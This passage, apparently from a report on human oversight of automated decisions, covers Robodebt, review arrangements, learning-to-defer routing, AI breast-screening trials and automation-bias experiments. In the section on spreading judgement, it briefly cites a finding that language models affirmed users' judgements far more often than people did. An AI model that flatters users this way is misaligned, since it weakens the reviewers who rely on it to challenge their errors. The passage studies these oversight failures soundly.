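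Chiodo and colleagues distinguish people who can only stop a process, people who make one choice at the end of it, and people who work back and forth with the system throughout. They favour the last arrangement for safety because it gives a person more chances to notice a problem. But this arrangement also makes it harder to tell afterwards whose contribution caused the harm. An office that wants close collaboration should therefore record who contributed what as the work proceeds.

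### Robodebt and the duties nobody performed

The debt notices that Australia's Robodebt staff processed under volume targets often relied on averaged income. The tax office had a figure for each person's annual earnings, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and the system would calculate that she owed money.

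Before Robodebt, compliance officers typically sought payslips from the employer. The scheme left welfare recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved a class-action settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

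| Duty | Who had the power to perform it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Establish that averaging was lawful | Ministers and senior officials, before launch | Departmental lawyers raised doubts in 2014, but the government obtained the Solicitor-General's opinion only in 2019 |
| Obtain evidence of fortnightly income | The agency, which could require it from employers | The agency passed the task to recipients |
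| Give staff time and authority to check notices | Managers who set the targets | The targets favoured volume |
| Stop the scheme when its method failed | Senior officials and ministers | It continued for more than two years after a tribunal member rejected the method |
| Repay the money | The government | Refunds began in 2020 |

Frontline staff do not appear in the middle column. A more conscientious officer could at most have spared the people whose files she handled, since she had no power to make averaging lawful.

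### Appeal and remedy

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have taken the question to a level where rulings are published, but the department did not appeal and kept sending notices to other people. Nobody had the duty to ask what one person's successful challenge meant for everyone else.

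Like any reviewer, the person who hears an appeal needs the full file, time to read it, and the power to replace the decision. Where it can, the office should also suspend the refusal or the debt until the appeal is decided, because someone who has already lost a home gains little from winning six months later.

A claimant should have a right to an answer even when no one can reconstruct how the software worked. Baum and colleagues argue that the right holds because it comes from the interests the decision-maker was supposed to protect. An office may be honest in replying, "We cannot tell how the system reached this result," but it should then decide the claim again from the evidence.

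In the arrears case, the appeals officer would read the employer's letter, grant the claim and pay the missing support from the date of the refusal. Someone else, named in advance, would then search for other refusals in which the summary had left out a similar letter, and reopen them without waiting for those claimants to appeal. If the refusal had led to an eviction, the office would owe compensation for that as well. The office might recover the cost from the supplier under their contract, but the claimant should not have to wait while the two argue.

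## Choosing where people sit in the system

To correct the arrears case, an appeals officer has to grant the claim, a colleague has to search for similar refusals, and someone at the supplier has to change how the software reads payments. Each of them sees different material at a different time and can change different things. An oversight architecture is the arrangement of who checks what, when, with what information and with what power to change it. In the most familiar one, a caseworker reviews every recommendation. In the benefits office, that left 490 errors a month, compared with 500 without review. Under a different arrangement, the same caseworkers can leave far fewer errors, or more.

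### Part of the decision, or a check on it

Baum and Laux call a person's involvement in the loop "constitutive", because every decision needs it, and involvement on the loop "corrective", because the process would run without it. One person can be involved in both ways. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver's involvement there is constitutive. The car chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver's involvement in routing is corrective. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

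Corrective involvement also differs in timing. A benefits supervisor who can stop a refusal before the letter goes out exercises what Baum and Laux call synchronous control. A manager who reads last week's refusals and has the settings changed exercises asynchronous control. Control is anticipatory when a policy team forbids the software to refuse any claim with an unread letter on file. The length of the delay is less important than whether the decision has taken effect. A supervisor who reviews the day's refusals every evening can still protect those claimants if the office posts the letters afterwards, but she can protect only later claimants if the letters have already gone out.

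Baum and Laux argue that well-prepared corrective oversight may protect people better than an approval step that has become routine. An office that replaces approval with monitoring should check the law first, because a refusal that is sent unless someone intervenes is likely to be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

A person's position in the system also doesn't show how she forms her judgement. A judge may weigh a risk score alongside her own reading of a case. But a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for years may have learned to see danger as the system represents it, even when she overrides an alert. If so, she is no longer an independent check on the process, even though she stands outside it. When one person must both make and oversee decisions, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level or showing her where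 her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

### Three layers of oversight

The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed from the Dagstuhl seminar separates the task, including the people who do it with the AI system, from its oversight. It divides oversight into three layers.

- **Real-time oversight** corrects single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist changes an error in one patient's AI-generated report.
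- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and changes the software, the task or the organisation. A developer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces the law and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

The people in each layer have powers that the others lack. A caseworker can grant one claim but can't change how the software reads payslips, while an analyst can get the software changed, though usually too late to help the claimants whose refusals revealed the fault. The layers therefore need a way to pass information between them, so that a caseworker who finds a third misread arrears payment can report the pattern to someone who must act on it. Robodebt had no such way to apply what was learned from one person's successful appeal to everyone else's debts.

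Spot checks belong mainly to the systemic layer. An auditor takes a random sample of finished claims and decides each one again from the full file. A sample of 200 takes 30 hours to read at nine minutes a file and, if the error rate is 5%, contains about ten errors. The claimants affected benefit only if the office reopens their claims. But the sample lets the office estimate its error rate, including errors in claims that no one had flagged. Totals can also reveal unfairness that a single file can't, such as the office refusing one group of claimants far more often than others in similar circumstances.

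Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Doing so exposed gaps in responsibility. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template cause less harm.

### Who judges first

When the software assesses each case first and a person then approves it, someone signs every decision and could in principle catch any error. How much that person can correct depends on what the approval step lets them do. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. A driver who is offered one route can only accept or reject it. A second driver, offered several routes, can choose the best of them, and a third, whose planner asks for the purpose of the journey, may learn that the train would be better. A caseworker who can only block the software's refusal of a claim is like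 the first driver. One who can also grant the claim is like the second, and one who can tell the software to re-examine a particular payment is more like the third.

The caseworker can also decide first, from the file, and the software then flags any decision that looks wrong. This keeps the software's answer from influencing her first judgement and gives her daily practice in assessing claims. This arrangement mainly corrects people's mistakes, and it saves no labour.

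The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested this kind of safety net by adding an AI reading to routine screening. The AI system flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, for an extra human review. Readers recalled 55 of those women for further tests, and 11 had cancer, or about one for every 122 extra reviews. Most of these reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. Readers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which suggests that a system that could use those images would raise fewer false alarms.

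### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Caseworkers who review every claim spend most of their time on claims the software has decided correctly. Suppose the software gives each recommendation a confidence score, and the 1,000 claims with the lowest scores contain 300 of the month's 500 errors. If caseworkers review only those claims, and still catch 40% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations, they correct 120 errors and add 14. That leaves 394 errors, 96 fewer than when they reviewed all 10,000 claims.

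They would also have more time for each claim. Checking 10,000 claims at 90 seconds each takes 250 hours, while reading 1,000 files in full at nine minutes each takes 150 hours. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 70%, the office is left with 304 errors.

The simplest way to route claims is to send a caseworker every claim on which the software's confidence falls below a cut-off. But low confidence shows only that the software may be wrong, not that a caseworker would do better. *Learning to defer* is a method of training a model to take into account both the software's chance of error and the caseworker's.

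The developer collects past claims for which three things are known: what was in the file, what the right answer was, and what a caseworker decided. The model learns to decide claims and, at the same time, to choose which ones to hand over. Each wrong decision that the model makes itself adds one penalty point. When it hands a claim over, the penalty is one point if the caseworker got it wrong, plus a small charge, c, for her time. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible, which pushes it towards this rule:

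hand over a claim if P(caseworker wrong) + c < P(model wrong)

The model's chance of error and the caseworker's both depend on the claim. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong on claims with handwritten letters and on claims with foreign pensions, while caseworkers get 5% of the first kind wrong and 30% of the second. Caseworkers should then decide the claims with handwritten letters and the model should decide those with foreign pensions, even though the model is equally likely to be wrong on both. The office may do better still by finding someone who understands foreign pensions.

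Routing fails when the software is confidently wrong. In the arrears case, the March income is well above the limit and the software has not taken account of the letter that explains it. It may therefore report high certainty, and the claim would never reach a caseworker. If the software's certainty were unrelated to its errors, the 1,000 least certain claims would contain only about 50 of the 500 errors. Careful review of those claims, with the 70% catch rate, would leave 484 errors in total. The caseworkers would not notice the other 450 because they would never see those claims. The office can detect this failure only by checking a random sample of the claims that the software did not send to caseworkers.

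A system's confidence can also mislead when the cases change. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. The live images differed from the older data that the researchers had used to set the system's thresholds, so they monitored how often it would have recalled women and adjusted the thresholds during the study.

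A change of reviewers causes a different problem, because the model has learned when to rely on particular people. Suppose the experienced caseworkers leave, and their replacements catch only 30% of the errors sent to them and wrongly change 10% of the correct recommendations. The model would still send them the same 1,000 claims, and the office would end up with 480 errors instead of 304. The performance of staff who stay may change too, since a day of only difficult claims is more tiring than a mixed one. Once routing begins, the office also stops learning how well caseworkers would decide the claims that the software keeps. It can find out by giving each caseworker some randomly chosen claims of every kind, and then retrain the model on the results.

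Under any of these methods, the software determines which claimants get a person's attention, so the office should be able to justify the cut-off itself.

### What breast screening shows

Breast screening is the best-tested case, partly because follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that readers missed. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram. One meta-analysis estimated that this finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. However, double reading takes a great deal of radiologists' time, and radiologists are in short supply. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, groups the uses of AI into three types: an independent second reader, a triage system that determines how many people read each image, and a tool that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist.

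In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the Swedish MASAI trial, which combined triage with marking. The hospital's software randomly assigned each woman to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On examinations scoring 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then looked at the areas the system had marked.

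*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), which covers all of the nearly 106,000 women, reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Finding more cancers is not always better, because some early growths would never have caused harm. The stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

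That result came in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it had set out to do, but did not establish that interval cancers fell. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, against 73.8% with double reading, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity) in both groups.

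Every examination was read by at least one radiologist, and only radiologists could recall a woman. They could also refer difficult images to a consensus meeting. Their instructions were to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they clearly did not just approve the system's alerts. In the trial's first analysis, of about 80,000 women, they recalled 189 of the 490 in that category, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

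MASAI is therefore good evidence for reducing second readings, but much weaker evidence for removing the first reading. A health service would be most tempted to remove the first reading for examinations with low scores. Without a reader, screening would have missed six cancers in the first analysis. Radiologists found them among 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 readings.

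The trial also didn't test independent human judgement. Lång and colleagues chose to show radiologists the score, expecting it to make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. They warn that radiologists could come to rely on the system too much. The radiologists all worked at one centre, most had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' could read alone. A larger, £10 million trial has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

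### When a second reviewer helps

The benefits office might consider copying double reading by assigning two caseworkers to every claim. The result depends on how their decisions are combined. If they judge independently and either can overturn a recommendation, a wrong one survives only when both miss it, so the catch rate rises from 40% to 1 − 0.6², or 64%. But either can also overturn a correct recommendation, so the false override rate nearly doubles, to 3.96%, and the office ends up with about 556 errors, more than with no review. If both must agree to change a recommendation, they catch only 16% of errors but introduce almost no new ones, which leaves about 424.

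A third caseworker could settle the disagreements. This gives the same outcome as having all three vote on every claim, since a third vote matters only when the first two differ. The table is based on the assumption that the third caseworker is as accurate as the others and judges independently.

| Arrangement for 10,000 claims | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
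| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One caseworker on every claim | 10,000 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| One caseworker on the 1,000 least certain claims | 1,000 | 120 | 14 | 394 |
| The same, with time to catch 70% of errors | 1,000 | 210 | 14 | 304 |
| Two caseworkers, either can overturn | 20,000 | 320 | 376 | 556 |
| Two caseworkers, both must agree to overturn | 20,000 | 80 | 4 | 424 |
| Two caseworkers, a third settles disagreements | About 20,600 | 176 | 11 | 335 |

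Colleagues are rarely independent, because they have had the same training and look at the same screen. If they always made the same decisions, the second person would add nothing, and both two-person rules would leave 490 errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions to override, the totals move halfway to 490, to about 523 if either can overturn and 457 if both must agree.

The better rule also depends on which mistakes the two caseworkers share. Suppose both miss the same errors, because the six-line summary hides the same letters from them, but their false overrides are unrelated. Requiring agreement then prevents nearly all the false overrides without losing any corrections, and leaves 304 errors. Letting either caseworker overturn a recommendation alone leaves 676. Suppose instead that they notice different errors but have learned the same mistaken rule about arrears, so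 they wrongly overturn the same correct recommendations. Letting either overturn a recommendation then leaves 370 errors, while requiring agreement leaves 610. An office therefore can't tell which rule to adopt until it has compared its reviewers' mistakes.

### AI and people as independent judges

An AI system might make a good second judge because it is likely to make different mistakes from a person. With the error rates used earlier (5% for the software, 8% for a caseworker working alone and 1% for both on the same claim), the two would disagree on 1,100 of 10,000 claims. An arbitrator who settles 80% of the disagreements correctly leaves 220 errors, and another 100 pass unnoticed because the caseworker and the software agree on the wrong answer. The total of 320 is much better than the 500 errors the software would make alone, but the office has to pay for 10,000 full human decisions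 as well as the arbitration.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women to compare pairs of radiologists with pairs in which an AI system read first and a radiologist second. The second radiologist agreed with a first radiologist 92.8% of the time and with the AI system 80.3% of the time. Some of the extra disagreement came from the AI system's false alarms, and final decisions were less accurate when it read first (80.8% against 85.0%). But second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading if it came from the AI system. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or an AI system raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would, so the readers may have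 been unusually alert.

Arbitration can also discard a correct answer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with one from Google's system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would at work. The result was no worse than with two human readers, with sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Sensitivity was low because the count included cancers found up to 39 months later. Human readings before arbitration fell by about 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%.

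Either the AI system or the first reader flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall afterwards. In all, the arbitrators overruled the system on 93 women who did have cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases that could be checked, the system had marked the wrong place, so arbitrators who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had a reasonable ground, other than distrust of AI, for rejecting the alert. Avoiding these 36 rejections would have required a more accurate system, though a better explanation might have changed the decision in some of the other cases.

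The extra arbitration can also move work to scarcer staff. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study across five services, estimates that using AI as a second reader would cut total reading time by 32.1% but raise arbitration readings by 60.3%. In some services, radiographers can do initial readings but not arbitration.

Panels suit questions that have no answer to look up, such as whether a claimant had good reason to miss a deadline. Unlike a vote, a panel lets members exchange reasons and produce a joint explanation. But panels are slow, and a confident first speaker can sway the other members. Asking each member to write down a provisional decision before the discussion keeps some of their independence. Screening services reserve consensus meetings for difficult images, and a benefits office could reserve panels for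 difficult claims.

### Spreading judgement without losing responsibility

No one in the benefits office knows everything that oversight requires. Caseworkers know how employers pay arrears, the supplier knows how the software handles payments, and the claimant knows about the letter. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. Banks worries that confident AI output will make professionals less likely to consult each other, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. If the same happens in the benefits office, an AI assistant would be less likely than a colleague to challenge a caseworker who asks whether her refusal is sound.

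Adding people or systems doesn't guarantee more independent judgement. Hill points out that several AI systems may reuse the same data or framing of a problem, while a single well-supported analysis can be easier to inspect. If three tools all read the six-line summary, they will agree about the March payment, but their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

Sharing a task can also make each person less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other. Suppose a caseworker working alone catches 40% of errors, but two caseworkers catch only 25% each because they know someone else will look. Even if they judge independently and either can overturn a decision, together they catch 44%. Doubling the number of reviewers therefore adds only four percentage points, before counting false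 overrides.

Two people reviewing a refusal are more useful if they check different things. One could check the income evidence and the other how the rules were applied, with each recording a conclusion before seeing the other's. The office still has to name one person who is responsible for the refusal, because if each reviewer signs off only half of the decision, the claimant can be left with nobody who can explain all of it.

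The same applies between organisations. The supplier maintains and updates the software over a longer period that includes the office's setup, use and inspection, so an update can undo a limit that the office tested last year. Their contract should specify who tells whom about a pattern of errors, how quickly the supplier must respond, and who can suspend the software in the meantime.

Most offices will need more than one of the arrangements below. The benefits office might send doubtful claims to caseworkers, review a sample of the rest, and require individual approval where a refusal could cause someone to lose their home.

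| Purpose | Architecture that fits it best | What it depends on | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving each person someone who can explain and answer for the decision | Approval of every case, kept for grave decisions | The full file, time to read it, and power to change the result | Volume turns approval into a reflex |
| Correcting the software's errors with limited staff | AI first, with doubtful cases routed to people | Errors that cluster where the software is unsure | Confident errors reach nobody |
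| Catching what people miss | Person first, AI as second reader | A low rate of false alarms | Staff spend their time dismissing flags |
| Correcting errors that only one judge makes | Independent parallel judgements with arbitration | Different mistakes, and a good arbitrator | Arbitrators reject correct alerts, and shared errors pass |
| Settling questions of judgement | Panel | Members who form their own view first | Members follow the first or most senior speaker |
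| Knowing the error rate and noticing sudden failure | Random spot checks after the fact | A fresh decision from the full file | Help comes late, or only to later claimants |
| Removing the cause of repeated errors | Oversight of the whole system | Power to change or suspend the software | Individual harm disappears in the totals |
| Preserving expertise | Person first, without seeing the AI's answer, on a sample of cases | Regular practice and feedback | Managers cut the practice when work piles up |

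## Designing the review so that people do not simply agree

Sending doubtful claims to a caseworker helps only if she disagrees with the software when it is wrong, and even skilled people often don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

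A hospital is unlikely to tolerate a product that was wrong that often, so these figures can't be used to predict what happens in a clinic. But the radiologists could see the images and most could rate them correctly without help, so the trouble arose only when the screen also showed an answer.

### Failing to check and failing to object

Automation complacency is checking a system less because it usually works. A caseworker who stops opening payslips after a month of accurate summaries has become complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The caseworker shows this bias if she opens the payslips, sees that the March payment covered three months and still accepts the recommended refusal.

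Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the caseworker refuses the claimant with the arrears. An approval screen mainly leads to errors of this kind. A dashboard of alerts mainly leads to errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, if a claimant's letter mentions an eviction next week and the software doesn't flag it, the caseworker may leave the claim in the ordinary queue.

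An office can often tell complacency from bias by logging which documents its caseworkers open. If they never opened the payslip, the office should look at their workload and where the screen puts the payslip. If they read it and still agreed with the recommendation, more time won't help much, and the office should change when and how the recommendation appears.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Experts and novices are both susceptible. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

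### Why attentive people miss errors

People become complacent about checking a system when they also have manual work to do. They give their attention to whatever seems to need it, and a system that has worked correctly all week seems to need it least. A caseworker who also has to answer the telephone will check summaries less, and on most days this does no harm.

A first answer also affects how people judge the evidence they see next, which psychologists call anchoring. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study that gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed experienced agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted the influence, whereas the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. An office therefore learns little by asking caseworkers whether the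 recommendation influenced them.

Attention also fades with time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports that people cannot attend efficiently to rare, unpredictable signals for hours at a time. The longer they watch, the worse they get at telling a signal from its background.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searching for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In breast screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when only 1% of cases contained a cancer, readers missed cancers they found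 when half the cases contained one. The usual explanation, given in Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner when they haven't found anything.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around letters in an image. As the model became more accurate, they did better overall but became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter. If AI advice is wrong on 2% of claims, a caseworker who reviews 20 randomly chosen claims a day will see a mistake about once every two and a half days.

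Trying harder does little to stop people from missing targets because they are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that people have little voluntary control over this effect, which may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

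A simpler remedy is to let reviewers correct their last response. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people miss some targets because they have got used to answering "nothing there" and respond too fast, and that they can catch these slips if they are able to go back. Reading a benefits file is slower than searching a picture, so the gain may be smaller, but a button that reopens the previous claim is easy to add.

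The office can also make errors less rare among the claims caseworkers review. If they review only the least certain claims, as in the earlier routing example, 30% contain an error, compared with 5% if they review everything.

### What happened when doctors got bad advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI errors mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. The 44 doctors, tested in Pakistan in mid-2025, had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

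Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases caused all of the loss, scores on each of them fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

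*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The AI recommendation was ALS instead, and it cited a muscle test that was not in her file. A doctor could have caught the error by looking for the test. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped, only that a large problem remained after it.

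A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to reduce the problem. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was an average of those given by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

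The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave doctors new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. The improvement may have come mostly from that evidence. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. An office that copied the traffic light would need the other models to make different mistakes, because a green light on a shared mistake could make reviewers more likely to accept it.

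In both trials, the doctors who received planted errors got wrong recommendations half the time. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a system that starts well and then fails. They recruited 48 participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. It was actually right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

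Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI system alone. From the second block on they did better than the system but worse than people judging without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a failing system might therefore not learn of the problem for a long time.

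### Deciding before seeing the answer

Schlicker and colleagues also tested the most popular remedy, which is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Half the participants classified the recording themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, final accuracy was 52% for those who had decided first and 65% for those who had seen the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and wide variation between participants, that difference may not be reliable, but it gives no sign that deciding first helps.

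An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. When the AI had misread the plate, people followed its mistake 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The share of correct choices in these cases rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time.

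The two studies' results conflict only for cases where the advice is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant difference between them, so their result is not separate evidence for deciding first. Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals, including those with right and wrong advice (57% against 56% for spotting the ingredient).

One likely reason is that people could check the meal advice more easily than the heart-sound advice. Someone who chose the rice and then reads that the AI recommends replacing the chicken can see the rice by looking at the photograph again, but a doctor who heard a murmur and then reads "normal" can only replay the same ambiguous recording. The meal designs also gave people an explanation to examine on the second look, while the heart-sound system gave only a label. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence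 of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

The claim of 96% accuracy probably mattered too. Among participants who decided first, unaided accuracy held steady across the four blocks, but confidence in those answers dropped. They seem to have taken each disagreement with the advice as evidence that they were wrong. The studies also differ in their participants and in how the errors appeared, so nobody can say which difference was decisive. It would help to run an experiment that keeps the task constant and varies only how easily people can check the advice.

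Other evidence is just as mixed. Bihorac reports a trial by Everett and colleagues in which 70 American doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not significant. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people diagnosing skin conditions, in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first.

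Deciding first takes time, and participants in the meal experiment least liked the designs that protected them best. The main value of deciding first may be the record it leaves. In the heart-sound study, people formed reasonable judgements and then abandoned them. If the office keeps the caseworker's first answer, it can treat a disagreement with the AI as a warning and send the claim to someone else, instead of letting her overwrite that answer.

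However, the software should not have access to her answer before giving its own. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the Everett trial, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had already received them, but in only 3% when the AI went first. Agreement from an AI that has already received the doctor's diagnoses is therefore worth very little as a second opinion.

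### Explanations, confidence and alternatives

Designers often add explanations of the AI's output, hoping that people will spot faulty reasoning. Bihorac recounts a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions cut their accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used raised accuracy only to 63.9%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and that gain was not statistically significant.

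Fluent explanations can make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. In the skin study, they lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21% in those cases, though they raised it by about 13% when the AI was right. Doctors' accuracy held steady because they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than doctors did. A new caseworker is more like the students, and may treat a well-written rationale as part of the evidence.

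Explanations do help in some settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence, often with the help of relevant explanations or indications of the system's confidence. Three of those 11 also found some over-reliance or bias, especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. For a caseworker, a useful explanation is probably one she can check in seconds. If she sees only "Income exceeded the limit in March", she has to trust the software, but a link to the March payslip, with the software's reading beside it, lets her spot a mistake.

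Showing the AI's confidence has a similar weakness. One version of the meal experiment did this whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. A system that is confidently wrong, as in the arrears case, will also reassure the caseworker just when they should doubt it. The traffic light in the nudge trial by Qazi and colleagues had the advantage of coming from other models. A single accuracy figure for the whole system is riskier, because it goes out of date when the system starts to fail.

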